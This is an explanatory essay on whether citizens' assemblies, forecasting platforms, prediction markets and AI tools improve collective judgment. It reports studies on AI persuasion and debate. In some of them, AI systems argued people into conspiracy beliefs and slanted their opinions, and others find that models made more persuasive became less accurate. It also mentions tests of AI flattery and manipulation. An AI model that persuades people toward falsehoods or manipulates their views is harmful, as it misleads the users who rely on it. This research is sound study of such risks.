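The Dallas participants were volunteers, which makes the control group an imperfect comparison. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) dealt with this problem by assigning people to groups by lottery. Tanzania had found natural gas worth about fifteen times its annual national income and had to decide what to do with it. The researchers surveyed 2,001 adults across the country and randomly chose some to watch a half-hour film about the options, and others to watch the film and attend a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam. Of the 401 people invited to the poll, 370 came. The analysis kept the other 31 in their assigned group, so differences in willingness to attend can't explain the results.

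The table gives the effects a few weeks later, in standard deviations. A change of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 62nd percentile.

| Measure | Film only | Film and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| Support for exporting the gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
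| Support for spending on social services | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |

People learned something from the film, but it didn't change their opinions. Deliberation clearly changed three of the five opinions, and its effect on transparency was borderline. This is the best evidence that deliberation does more than inform people. It doesn't show that talking to fellow citizens caused these changes, because the participants also spent much of the two days questioning experts.

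### What governments did with the advice

Ireland's assembly on abortion is the best-known success. Since 1983 the country's constitution had given a fetus a right to life equal to its mother's, which ruled out abortion in almost all cases. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners. In the final votes, 87% opposed keeping the clause unchanged, and 64% wanted abortion to be available for any reason, mostly up to 12 or 22 weeks. A parliamentary committee backed repeal and a 12-week limit. In May 2018 voters repealed the clause by 66% to 34%, and that December parliament passed a law with the 12-week limit.

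The referendum might have gone the same way without the assembly. Many people had turned against the clause in 2012 after the death of Savita Halappanavar, whose hospital had refused to end her pregnancy while she was miscarrying. Three-quarters of voters told an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ that they had always known how they would vote. The assembly more plausibly influenced politicians, who had avoided the subject for years and could now point to ordinary people whose recommendations went further than most commentators expected. An assembly's support also doesn't guarantee that the public will agree. In March 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed from a later assembly's work, although the government had weakened that assembly's wording on care.

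In France, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens how to fairly cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030. He promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They made 149 in June 2020, and he rejected three almost at once, including a tax on dividends. Others became law in a weaker form. For instance, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. The news site Reporterre judged that the government had adopted about 10% of the proposals unchanged, while the government counted most of them as adopted in whole or in part. The citizens gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

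The two assemblies had very different tasks. The Irish one dealt with a single constitutional question, which voters could settle in a day. The French one produced a long list of measures. Many of these would cost some industry money, giving it a reason to lobby. So the different results are weak evidence of which group deliberated better.

Authorities accept at least half of the recommendations in about two cases out of three, according to *What are the hard conversations happening around the world?*, a blog post that relays OECD figures. But accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. Governments also choose which questions to ask, and may ask for advice they already want to follow. The records are also incomplete. Chwalisz acknowledged in 2020 that much of the information on the 289 cases then known was missing.

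### Is a changed opinion a better one?

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė suggest judging these exercises by the integrity of their design, the quality of the deliberation, their influence on decisions and their effect on the wider public. An assembly could do well on all four and still give bad advice. Finding out whether deliberation makes people wiser requires looking for signs that their conclusions improved, and every available sign is incomplete.

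Factual knowledge is the easiest thing to measure. The Tanzanian quiz tested whether participants knew when and where the gas had been found and roughly how much money it would bring in. People need such facts, but they can know them and still have no idea how to spend the proceeds. Agreement with experts isn't a much better measure of wisdom. Deliberation brought Tanzanians closer to most economists on exporting the gas, but left them as keen as before to spend the revenue quickly, against the traditional advice of the International Monetary Fund. It also turned them against cash payments, which some economists recommend as a protection against corruption. When experts disagree, agreeing with one group of them proves little. The choice also depends on values, since a poor family may have good reason to want a clinic now instead of a larger fund later.

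Consistency is another possible sign. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) describes a deliberative poll of 175 Pennsylvania voters in June 2025. Support for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion rose from 35% to 69%, while support for raising defence spending by 5% a year fell from 44% to 29%. At least 40% of the participants therefore wanted to defend Taiwan without backing the increase. Those views are consistent for anyone who thought existing forces were already a sufficient deterrent, a question the participants had discussed, but they could also reflect a wish for protection without paying for it.

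A group's preferences can also be consistent in a stricter, mathematical sense. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority then prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A, so whichever option wins, most people would rather have a different one. Condorcet discovered this problem too. It can't arise if the options lie along a line, such as low, medium and high spending, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean reported in 2013 that participants' rankings tended to fit such a line better after deliberative polls, especially on less familiar issues. That makes a majority vote more meaningful. But people can agree on the order of the options along the line and still choose badly.

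Researchers can also score the reasons people give. Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index in 2003 for parliamentary debates. Coders read each speech and record whether the speaker justifies a demand, appeals to the common good, respects other groups and opposing arguments, and looks for compromise. A bare demand to build a reactor scores 0 for justification, while the same demand with two fully explained reasons scores 3, the top mark. The reasons don't have to be true, so a fluent speaker with false beliefs can score very well. The index may also favour educated people. The political scientist Lynn Sanders warned in 1997 that deliberation tends to reward those who already know how to argue in the approved way.

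The best way to check a claim about what a policy will do is to see what happens later. The Pennsylvania participants discussed whether limits on rent increases would reduce the supply of housing. Researchers could ask people for probabilities on questions like this before and after deliberation, then calculate their Brier scores once the answers are known. None of these polls reports such scores, although collecting them would take little effort. The scores would still cover only the factual part of the decision.

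Another check is whether separate groups reach similar conclusions. In Dallas, Democrats' support for newborn bonds fell to 21%. When Pennsylvania's Democrats discussed a state version, their support fell only from 57% to 50%. Both groups became more doubtful, which is mildly reassuring, but they ended up 29 points apart. The comparison is rough because the year, the voters and the government that would pay were all different. A better test would take several samples from one population and have different teams brief them on the same question.

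### The critics' case

Critics doubt that these groups represent the public. Suppose that 60% of a population trusts the government, and that 6% of those who trust it accept an invitation to an assembly, compared with 2% of those who don't. About 82% of the volunteers will then trust the government, and balancing them by age and sex won't necessarily fix this. Fishkin and colleagues found little sign of such a bias in Dallas, where participants and controls began with similar general knowledge and similar respect for people who disagreed with them. The Tanzanian trial is less open to this criticism because 92% of those invited came, a rate few assemblies can expect.

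The organisers choose the topic, the experts and the briefing material, which gives them many chances to steer the result. They also do much of the research on the method. Fishkin holds the trademark on "Deliberative Polling" and helped to write the main studies of it, including the Tanzanian one. Sandefur and colleagues tested for some kinds of influence. They assigned facilitators to groups at random and found that a facilitator's own opinions had almost no effect on the participants'. They found no sign that people moved towards the initial views of their group, or of its men or its richer or better-educated members, but those estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Comparing groups also can't reveal a bias that affects all of them, such as a slant in the film or the briefing.

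Small samples are another weakness. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from October 2025, included 52 people from Colorado. If half of them support a proposal, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. A group this small can still suggest good ideas, but its results can't show precisely what the state would think.

Even a perfectly representative group leaves out almost everyone. The Tanzanian researchers looked for changes among the participants' neighbours and found none. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who think that voters mostly follow group loyalties, call the idea of an electorate reasoning its way to policies a "fairy tale". Fishkin replies that people have little reason to study an issue when they have one vote among millions, but behave differently when they are one of about a dozen in a room. His team has run online polls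 with up to 1,000 participants in 104 small groups. A small group can also help people who never attended. In Oregon, small panels of citizens have written short statements about ballot measures for the state to send to every voter. John Gastil and colleagues found in experiments that reading these statements improved voters' knowledge.

### How far the evidence reaches

The Tanzanian trial shows that deliberative polls pass the gain test for knowledge, but they haven't passed it for judgment, because changes of opinion and warmer feelings don't measure accuracy or how well people weigh values. They only partially pass the persistence test, since the Tanzanian gains lasted for weeks and some American changes lasted for months. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a government seeking advice can act on what people thought when the arguments were fresh, even if those opinions fade later. That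 works for advice on one decision, but it doesn't support the hope that deliberation will make the public permanently wiser. The Dallas participants' better knowledge of Congress ten months later is a small hint of transfer, since the weekend hadn't covered Congress.

Decision makers took the advice of Ireland's assembly into account, so it passes that part of the use test. It is less certain whether the assembly changed their decision. Sandefur and colleagues studied this question in a small experiment, showing the poll's results to randomly chosen members of the Tanzanian elite, including officials. Their opinions changed significantly on three of eight questions, and on one of the three they moved further from the public. The researchers measured only stated opinions, not later decisions.

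None of these exercises passes the outcome test. Ireland's new law did what the assembly had asked, but people who disagree about abortion also disagree about whether that was a good outcome. The Tanzanian advice might one day be easier to judge, at least financially, but ten years after the poll the country had not started building the plant it needed to export the gas.

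## Experiments in which AI helps people reason and deliberate

A citizens' assembly takes months to organise and involves about a hundred people. AI tools that help people reason could reach millions, and several groups have proposed ways to build them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), from an organisation that studies how society could handle advanced AI, describes five:

- notes that add missing context to misleading material anywhere on the internet, as Community Notes do on X
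- highlighting for sentences that are persuasive but misleading
- track records that show how reliable a public figure's past statements have been
- tests of whether AI systems flatter, manipulate or favour their makers
- a way to trace any claim back to the original evidence

Some of these tools would already be cheap. Forethought estimates that an AI system could write a note on a post for between one and ten cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Highlighting everything one person reads would cost at least a dollar an hour, and perhaps hundreds of dollars. The harder problem may be getting people to use good tools and distrust distorted ones. For example, a politician with a poor track record has a strong incentive to attack the ratings or sponsor a rival set.

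Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on an October 2025 talk by the head of a company that makes AI research tools, sorts such projects into two kinds. Some raise the ceiling by reasoning better than any person does now, for instance by working through a vast tree of possible futures. Others raise the floor by making everyone in society reason better. The speaker asks how people's ability to understand and steer the world could grow faster than their ability to disrupt or destroy it, the problem behind the adolescence comparison, but offers no answer. Neither piece reports a trial, but researchers have tested simpler kinds of help.

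### People with an AI assistant

In a study first released in 2024, Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Some people got an assistant that followed superforecasters' methods. Others got one that the researchers had told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group got an older model that gave no forecasts. People with either of the first two assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

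That passes the gain test, but oddly, the bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. When the researchers dropped one question with extreme answers, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. With only six questions, dropping one can change the results that much. People may also have benefited from discussing a question with any capable partner, whatever its advice.

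Comparing people who use AI with unaided people doesn't show whether the AI would have done better alone, which matters more now that the best AI forecasters match the best human ones. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments on many kinds of task. People with AI usually did better than people without it, but on average the pair did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Pairs tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

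A person working with an AI system can easily do worse than the AI alone. Suppose that the AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, that the person is right on 60%, and that their errors are unrelated. They are both right on 48% of the questions, both wrong on 8%, and disagree on 44%. If she settles each disagreement with a coin toss, the pair is right 70% of the time. To match the AI alone, she has to choose the right side in 73% of the disagreements, although her own first answer was right in only 27% of them. She could do this by always deferring to the AI, but then she would add nothing.

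Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used AI from before ChatGPT, and later results have been more mixed. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used search engines or any other method they chose. Some people left out important symptoms when they consulted the model, and others missed the right suggestion among several. The models dated from 2024, but a better model doesn't by itself make people describe symptoms fully.

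Robert Korom and colleagues got better results with a different design in a 2025 study at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The AI read clinicians' notes in the background and warned them when it detected a likely mistake, so they didn't have to think of asking. In almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These gains came in real work, and the clinicians acted on the advice. But patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, so the tool doesn't pass the outcome test.

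### Finding common ground

When people disagree about values, an assistant that knows the right answer is no help, because there may not be one. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for such cases and described it in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that legitimate decisions come from free and fair argument. It works in rounds:

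1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system puts forward those with the best predicted support.
4. The members rank these drafts and criticise the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in the light of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

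Researchers tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were other participants picked at random, so a professional might have done better. The AI also didn't check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could have ended up with a clear and widely supported statement of it.

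A more recent project uses AI only to prepare people for a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which Bakker also co-wrote, reports a randomised trial with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Beforehand, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was told not to push them towards any view. Others wrote answers to much the same questions alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

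Groups that talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than control groups on the Discourse Quality Index, which rates the reasons people give and the respect they show in a discussion. About 62% of them did better than the typical control group. Writing alone had no detectable effect on the groups' scores. It made people less sure that they understood the policy, but also made their opinions slightly more extreme. The chatbot mainly helped groups whose members disagreed at the start.

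In Elicit's terms, the chatbot seemed to raise the floor. It improved the contributions of both weak and strong speakers, whereas writing alone mainly helped those who were already strong. It also doesn't seem to have steered people's opinions. Chatbot users changed their minds sooner, but by the end of the discussion people in all three conditions had moved by similar amounts, 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale.

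The main result is less secure because the same language model, Google's Gemma 4, led the reflections and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to a style it had just encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The trial passes the gain test for the quality of discussion. It doesn't show that anyone reached a better conclusion, and because the last survey came right after the discussion, it can't show that the gain persisted.

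### Letting two AI systems argue

Debate is a way to use advisers who know more than the person they advise. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, in the hope that each would expose the other's errors. Most later experiments used AI judges or gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, with mixed results.

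Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half the participants in each experiment began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. They chose between two specific statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two answers whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change chance could easily explain.

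Hearing arguments from both sides corrected some mistakes, while hearing a lone advocate did not. But people started out below chance, and with roughly 90 judges, the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points either way. They may have ended up only slightly better than chance. The evidence that the improvement carried over to other questions is also weak. When Carro and colleagues tested people on a related question that the debate hadn't covered, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not clearly better than guessing.

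Combining several people's verdicts helped more. Majority votes in small groups were right 43.1% of the time before members read the debate and 62.5% after, and votes weighted by confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). This fits the laboratory finding that groups do well when members commit to an answer before they hear anyone else's.

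AI judges were less dependable. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. This pattern reversed in panels of different models. A company that replaced human judges with cheap copies of a single model would therefore lose much of the benefit of debate.

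### Persuasion, lost skill and similar opinions

Researchers have measured several ways the same abilities can do harm, of which persuasion is the best studied. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI system argue with about 2,200 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, so the effect passes both the gain and persistence tests.

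Costello and colleagues then tested whether AI could also spread conspiracy beliefs. In experiments released in January 2026, about 2,700 people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and people rated it more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. A corrective conversation afterwards undid the damage, and instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at misleading people. Truth seems to have an advantage in these conversations, but only when the AI is made to be accurate.

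Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on more than 700 political issues. Models persuaded best when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

Loss of skill is harder to study, because it may take years to appear. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students who never had one, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and did almost no harm in the exam. In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic reported a similar effect in adults. Programmers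 who learned a new tool with AI help scored 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who worked without help. The helped group wasn't significantly faster.

These people were learning something new, and it's less clear whether using AI erodes skills that experts already have. In a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI tool that points them out. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without the tool. Nobody assigned the tool at random, and other things may have changed at the clinics, so the drop is a warning sign more than a measurement of lost skill.

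AI can also make people's opinions more alike. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had roughly 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant the researchers had set to favour one side. They wrote more in favour of that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved the same way. If millions of people use an assistant with the same slant, their views could converge without anyone trying to persuade them.

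This could make a crowd less wise even while it makes each member wiser. Suppose that 100 people estimate a quantity, that their errors centre on the truth, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.05. By the earlier formula for correlated votes, their average is worth about 17 independent estimates. Now suppose they all consult the same AI system. Each person's squared error falls by a quarter, but the correlation rises to 0.2, so the average is worth fewer than five independent estimates. The squared error of the average is about 2.6 times what it was before.

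Those numbers are invented, and the danger isn't inevitable. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect among their forecasters and didn't consistently find it. But their participants used several different assistants for a short time. A society in which most people ask one or two models about everything would be a harder test.

### More results and less understanding

AI has raised output more in mathematics than in any other field, and mathematicians have begun to ask what the output is for. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explains why he helped write a declaration on preserving the discipline's autonomy. He writes that even mathematicians who are optimistic about AI worry that industry publicity distorts the picture of a field whose main goal is to expand human understanding. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because a solved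 problem was a good sign of understanding only as long as people had to understand the problem to solve it.

People can learn a great deal from a proof they didn't find themselves, so more results need not mean less understanding. But the quiz scores of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment are evidence that people can finish a task with AI and understand less of it, at least in programming.

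How much this matters for civilizational wisdom depends on how the result is used. An engineer can rely on a theorem that a computer has checked, just as patients benefit from drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. But a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement it was given. Someone still has to know whether it was the right statement and what to do with it, which will be harder in a society whose experts have stopped following the arguments.

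### Work that has no quick answer

Proofs and computer code can be checked within hours. Wisdom is mostly about problems where feedback comes late or never, such as deciding which line of research to pursue for the next five years. Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much this difference affects AI performance.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments, another AI system ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human expert with less than half the computing (2.3 times the efficiency, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. AI's efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The same models' final scores show no acceleration, so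 a claim that AI research judgment is improving faster depends heavily on the choice of measure.

The model in those tasks could learn from each result before it chose again. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) removed that advantage by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, without letting them try either. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed and were given with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with these verdicts about 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5.

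With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human standard is weak too. The researchers' agreement was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered view. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see whether the researchers were right.

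*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead tests whether AI can anticipate the problems and methods scientists chose in research they went on to publish. A proposal that doesn't match this research could still be a good idea that everybody missed, so experts also compared such proposals with human papers, without knowing which were which. They judged the AI's proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. Together, these results suggest that AI is already very good at improving its work when it gets feedback quickly, and much less reliable when it has to judge in advance. Unfortunately, most of the decisions that worry Sagan and Ord have to be judged in advance.

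### The circularity problem

People need good judgment to recognise the tools that would improve their judgment. All of these tools face this difficulty, and better engineering may not remove it. Someone who can't tell a sound argument from a slick one will have trouble choosing an adviser that offers sound ones. Costello's participants, for example, preferred the AI that argued for a conspiracy.

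People who handed the choice to AI would still need to check its advice, which takes the same judgment they wanted the AI to supply. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. A post from Anthropic on automated safety research cites a related warning by Bowkis and colleagues that an AI researcher is most dangerous on tasks that are hard to check, because flawed human judgment lets its errors through.

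The problem isn't hopeless, because people don't need perfect judgment to make progress. Imagine that a society repeatedly chooses between two new tools, one that would raise the accuracy of its decisions by five percentage points and one that would lower it by five. If it picks the better tool with probability *q*, the expected change at each choice is

5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 5

A society that chooses correctly 60% of the time gains one point per choice on average. If better accuracy also helps it choose the next tool, progress can speed up. At 40%, it loses one point per choice on average, and the losses can speed up in the same way. Whether a society gains or loses depends on whether its accuracy is above 50%, and tools designed to please their users could push it below.

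Debate may help here, since it improved the verdicts of people who knew little about the subject. A surer method is to score a tool's performance instead of relying on how convincing it seems. Anyone can give two AI advisers the same hundred forecasting questions, wait for the outcomes and compare their Brier scores, without understanding how either adviser works. Randomised trials can similarly measure how tools meant to help people affect their performance, and can show that a popular tool does harm. But scoring works only where people can eventually check the answer. On questions about the far future or about values, they have to assess the advice with the judgment they already have.

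## Judgment tools in daily use by governments, markets and platforms

Governments have had their own scored forecasts for more than a decade. Their response to these forecasts is some of the best evidence on whether decision makers make use of better judgment once they have it.

The US intelligence community opened an internal prediction market in 2010. Staff with security clearance traded points instead of money on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and the price served as the group's estimate of the probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before the market closed (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

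To test the market's accuracy, researchers took 99 questions from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports. The reports used phrases instead of numbers, so experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they seemed to imply. The market's forecasts missed by 30 percentage points on average, and the reports' missed by 42. Later news explains little of the difference, because the reports still missed by 39 points when the analysts allowed for what had happened since. But the analysts often disagreed about what a report meant, and their estimates were 50 points or more apart on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered. Some of the error measured for the reports may therefore have come from how the analysts interpreted them.

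Mandel (2019) also points out in *Too Soon to Tell* that intelligence reports combine many people's opinions, which makes it unclear what "crowd wisdom" added. These are good reasons to doubt the size of the market's lead. Still, an official who reads a vague sentence has to guess its meaning too, so the comparison is fairer to the reports' readers than to their writers. Neither source was well calibrated. Of 15 events the market gave roughly a 70% chance, only four happened.

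Access to classified information did not guarantee better forecasts. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the Good Judgment Project's volunteers beat the classified prediction market by 25% to 30%, though that figure comes from a talk by Tetlock, who led the project. But secret information sometimes helps a great deal. American intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, while Metaculus users did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022 (Institute for Progress, *Can policymakers trust forecasters*).

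Hardly anyone used the market's forecasts. One official told Samotin and colleagues that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited them over the market's entire run. None of the 25 people interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like the Good Judgment Project's in a report. No one has publicly named a decision that the market changed. But citations are an imperfect measure, since an analyst can consult a price without citing it, and without a comparison group nobody can tell what officials would have decided if the market hadn't existed.

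The US intelligence community's prediction market closed because it had no lasting owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's joint assessments, took the market on but then handed it back to IARPA, whose job is to develop new methods, not run them. Funding ran out in 2020.

Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April that year. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast on 30 to 40 questions at a time, using only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries in the first year, about 200 of them regulars. Ciocca and colleagues presented it as a model for the United States, but they based their praise on how many people took part. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters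 in the Cosmic Bazaar* notes that the government has not published the results. Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* reports that Cosmic Bazaar has since ended too, although the International Institute for Strategic Studies may revive its work.

A third programme has also closed. The US government backed a new public forecasting platform in 2022, which later moved to RAND, a research organisation. The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative holds 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions. When the programme was new, current and former officials gave, on average, a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years.

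The American market probably passes the gain test but fails the use test. Cosmic Bazaar has shown only that officials will take part, which is not one of the five tests.

### Why institutions avoid keeping score

Samotin and colleagues asked their interviewees how to turn a forecasting project into a permanent programme, and sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of interviews, lack of interest among decision makers in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were in 48%. Only 8% mentioned that the platform was hard to use. Most of the interviewees had some connection with forecasting projects, so they may have been too ready to blame others.

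Fear was part of the politics. One interviewee thought middle managers would be apprehensive because the scores "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Tetlock has suggested that American tournaments lapsed for this reason. The fear is reasonable even for someone with excellent judgment. Suppose an analyst gives ten unrelated events an 80% chance each, and all ten probabilities are exactly right. There is still an 89% chance that at least one of the events won't happen, and one miss is enough for a critic to attack the analyst. An analyst who writes "likely" is safer because, under the US intelligence community's standards, the word covers anything from 55% to 80%.

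Senior people also have the most to lose from having forecasts scored. They already have a reputation for knowing their subject, and a prediction market that counts a junior analyst's forecast the same as theirs can only threaten it. Ministers risk even more, because a written forecast that a flagship project has a 40% chance of failing will be quoted at the inquiry if it fails. The benefits of scoring forecasts go mostly to the public and to later governments, who don't decide who gets promoted.

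Some of the lack of interest is harder to condemn. One interviewee argued that few important decisions depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That's sometimes right. If failing to evacuate an embassy before an attack is ten times as bad as evacuating it, evacuation is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%. Revising the forecast from 20% to 40% wouldn't change the ambassador's decision, but revising it from 5% to 20% would. So a forecast is useful only near the probability at which someone would act differently, and forecasting platforms have seldom asked officials what that probability is.

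A former adviser at the British Treasury makes a similar complaint in *Why forecasting fails decision makers*. Senior officials often don't know which risks to ask about, and a minister's staff will probably send back a paper containing a bare percentage as too technical. The adviser thinks numbers are most useful when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart. The adviser now sells forecasting workshops and so has an interest in this view, but it matches what Samotin and colleagues heard. The view also suggests that a platform could do some good even if nobody reads its forecasts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, cites work by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised.

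Many interviewees thought one powerful sponsor would have been enough to save the American market. A rule might outlast a sponsor, and sixty percent of interviewees supported requiring analysts to cite the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement. Others expected analysts to treat such a rule as a formality. Nobody has tested whether a sponsor or a rule would work.

### Public prediction markets

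People are reluctant to have their judgment scored, and public prediction markets get around this by paying those who are right. Anyone can buy a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, and a trader with poor judgment loses money without any manager having to say so. According to Astral Codex Ten, prediction markets went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that Polymarket, one of the two largest exchanges, had handled $13.76 billion of trading from 1.72 million accounts by the time of the analysis it describes.

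Money in prediction markets goes mainly to questions that people enjoy betting on. Of the 600 Polymarket markets studied in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), 348 were about cryptocurrencies, 142 about sport and only 35 about geopolitics. Sport makes up most of the betting on Kalshi, the other large exchange.

Market prices have been accurate where there is plenty of money. In the 2024 US presidential race, both exchanges were more accurate than every poll-based forecasting model, nationally and in each state, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). This is closer to one success than to dozens, because polls that underestimate a candidate usually do so in many states at once. The markets leaned towards Donald Trump, while the models called the race about even. A price of 62 cents on the winner earns a better Brier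 score (0.14) than a coin-flip forecast (0.25), so a trader who had simply leaned Republican everywhere would have looked just as accurate.

The markets did worse on other questions. On control of the House of Representatives, a trader who used the polling site FiveThirtyEight's forecasts to bet against Kalshi's odds would have made 32 cents per dollar staked. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for six days and attracted little money, were also less accurate. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that superforecasters beat Polymarket on 25 central bank decisions, though the company has an interest in that result.

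A government therefore cannot assume that a price equals the probability of an event. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analysed 353 million trades and found that how often events happen at a given price depends on the subject, the time left and the amount of trading. A price also does not show how good the evidence behind it is, since a trader may be buying because of a secret document or a rumour on social media. The Lowy Institute contrasts this with American intelligence standards, which require analysts to state their confidence in the evidence as well as the probability.

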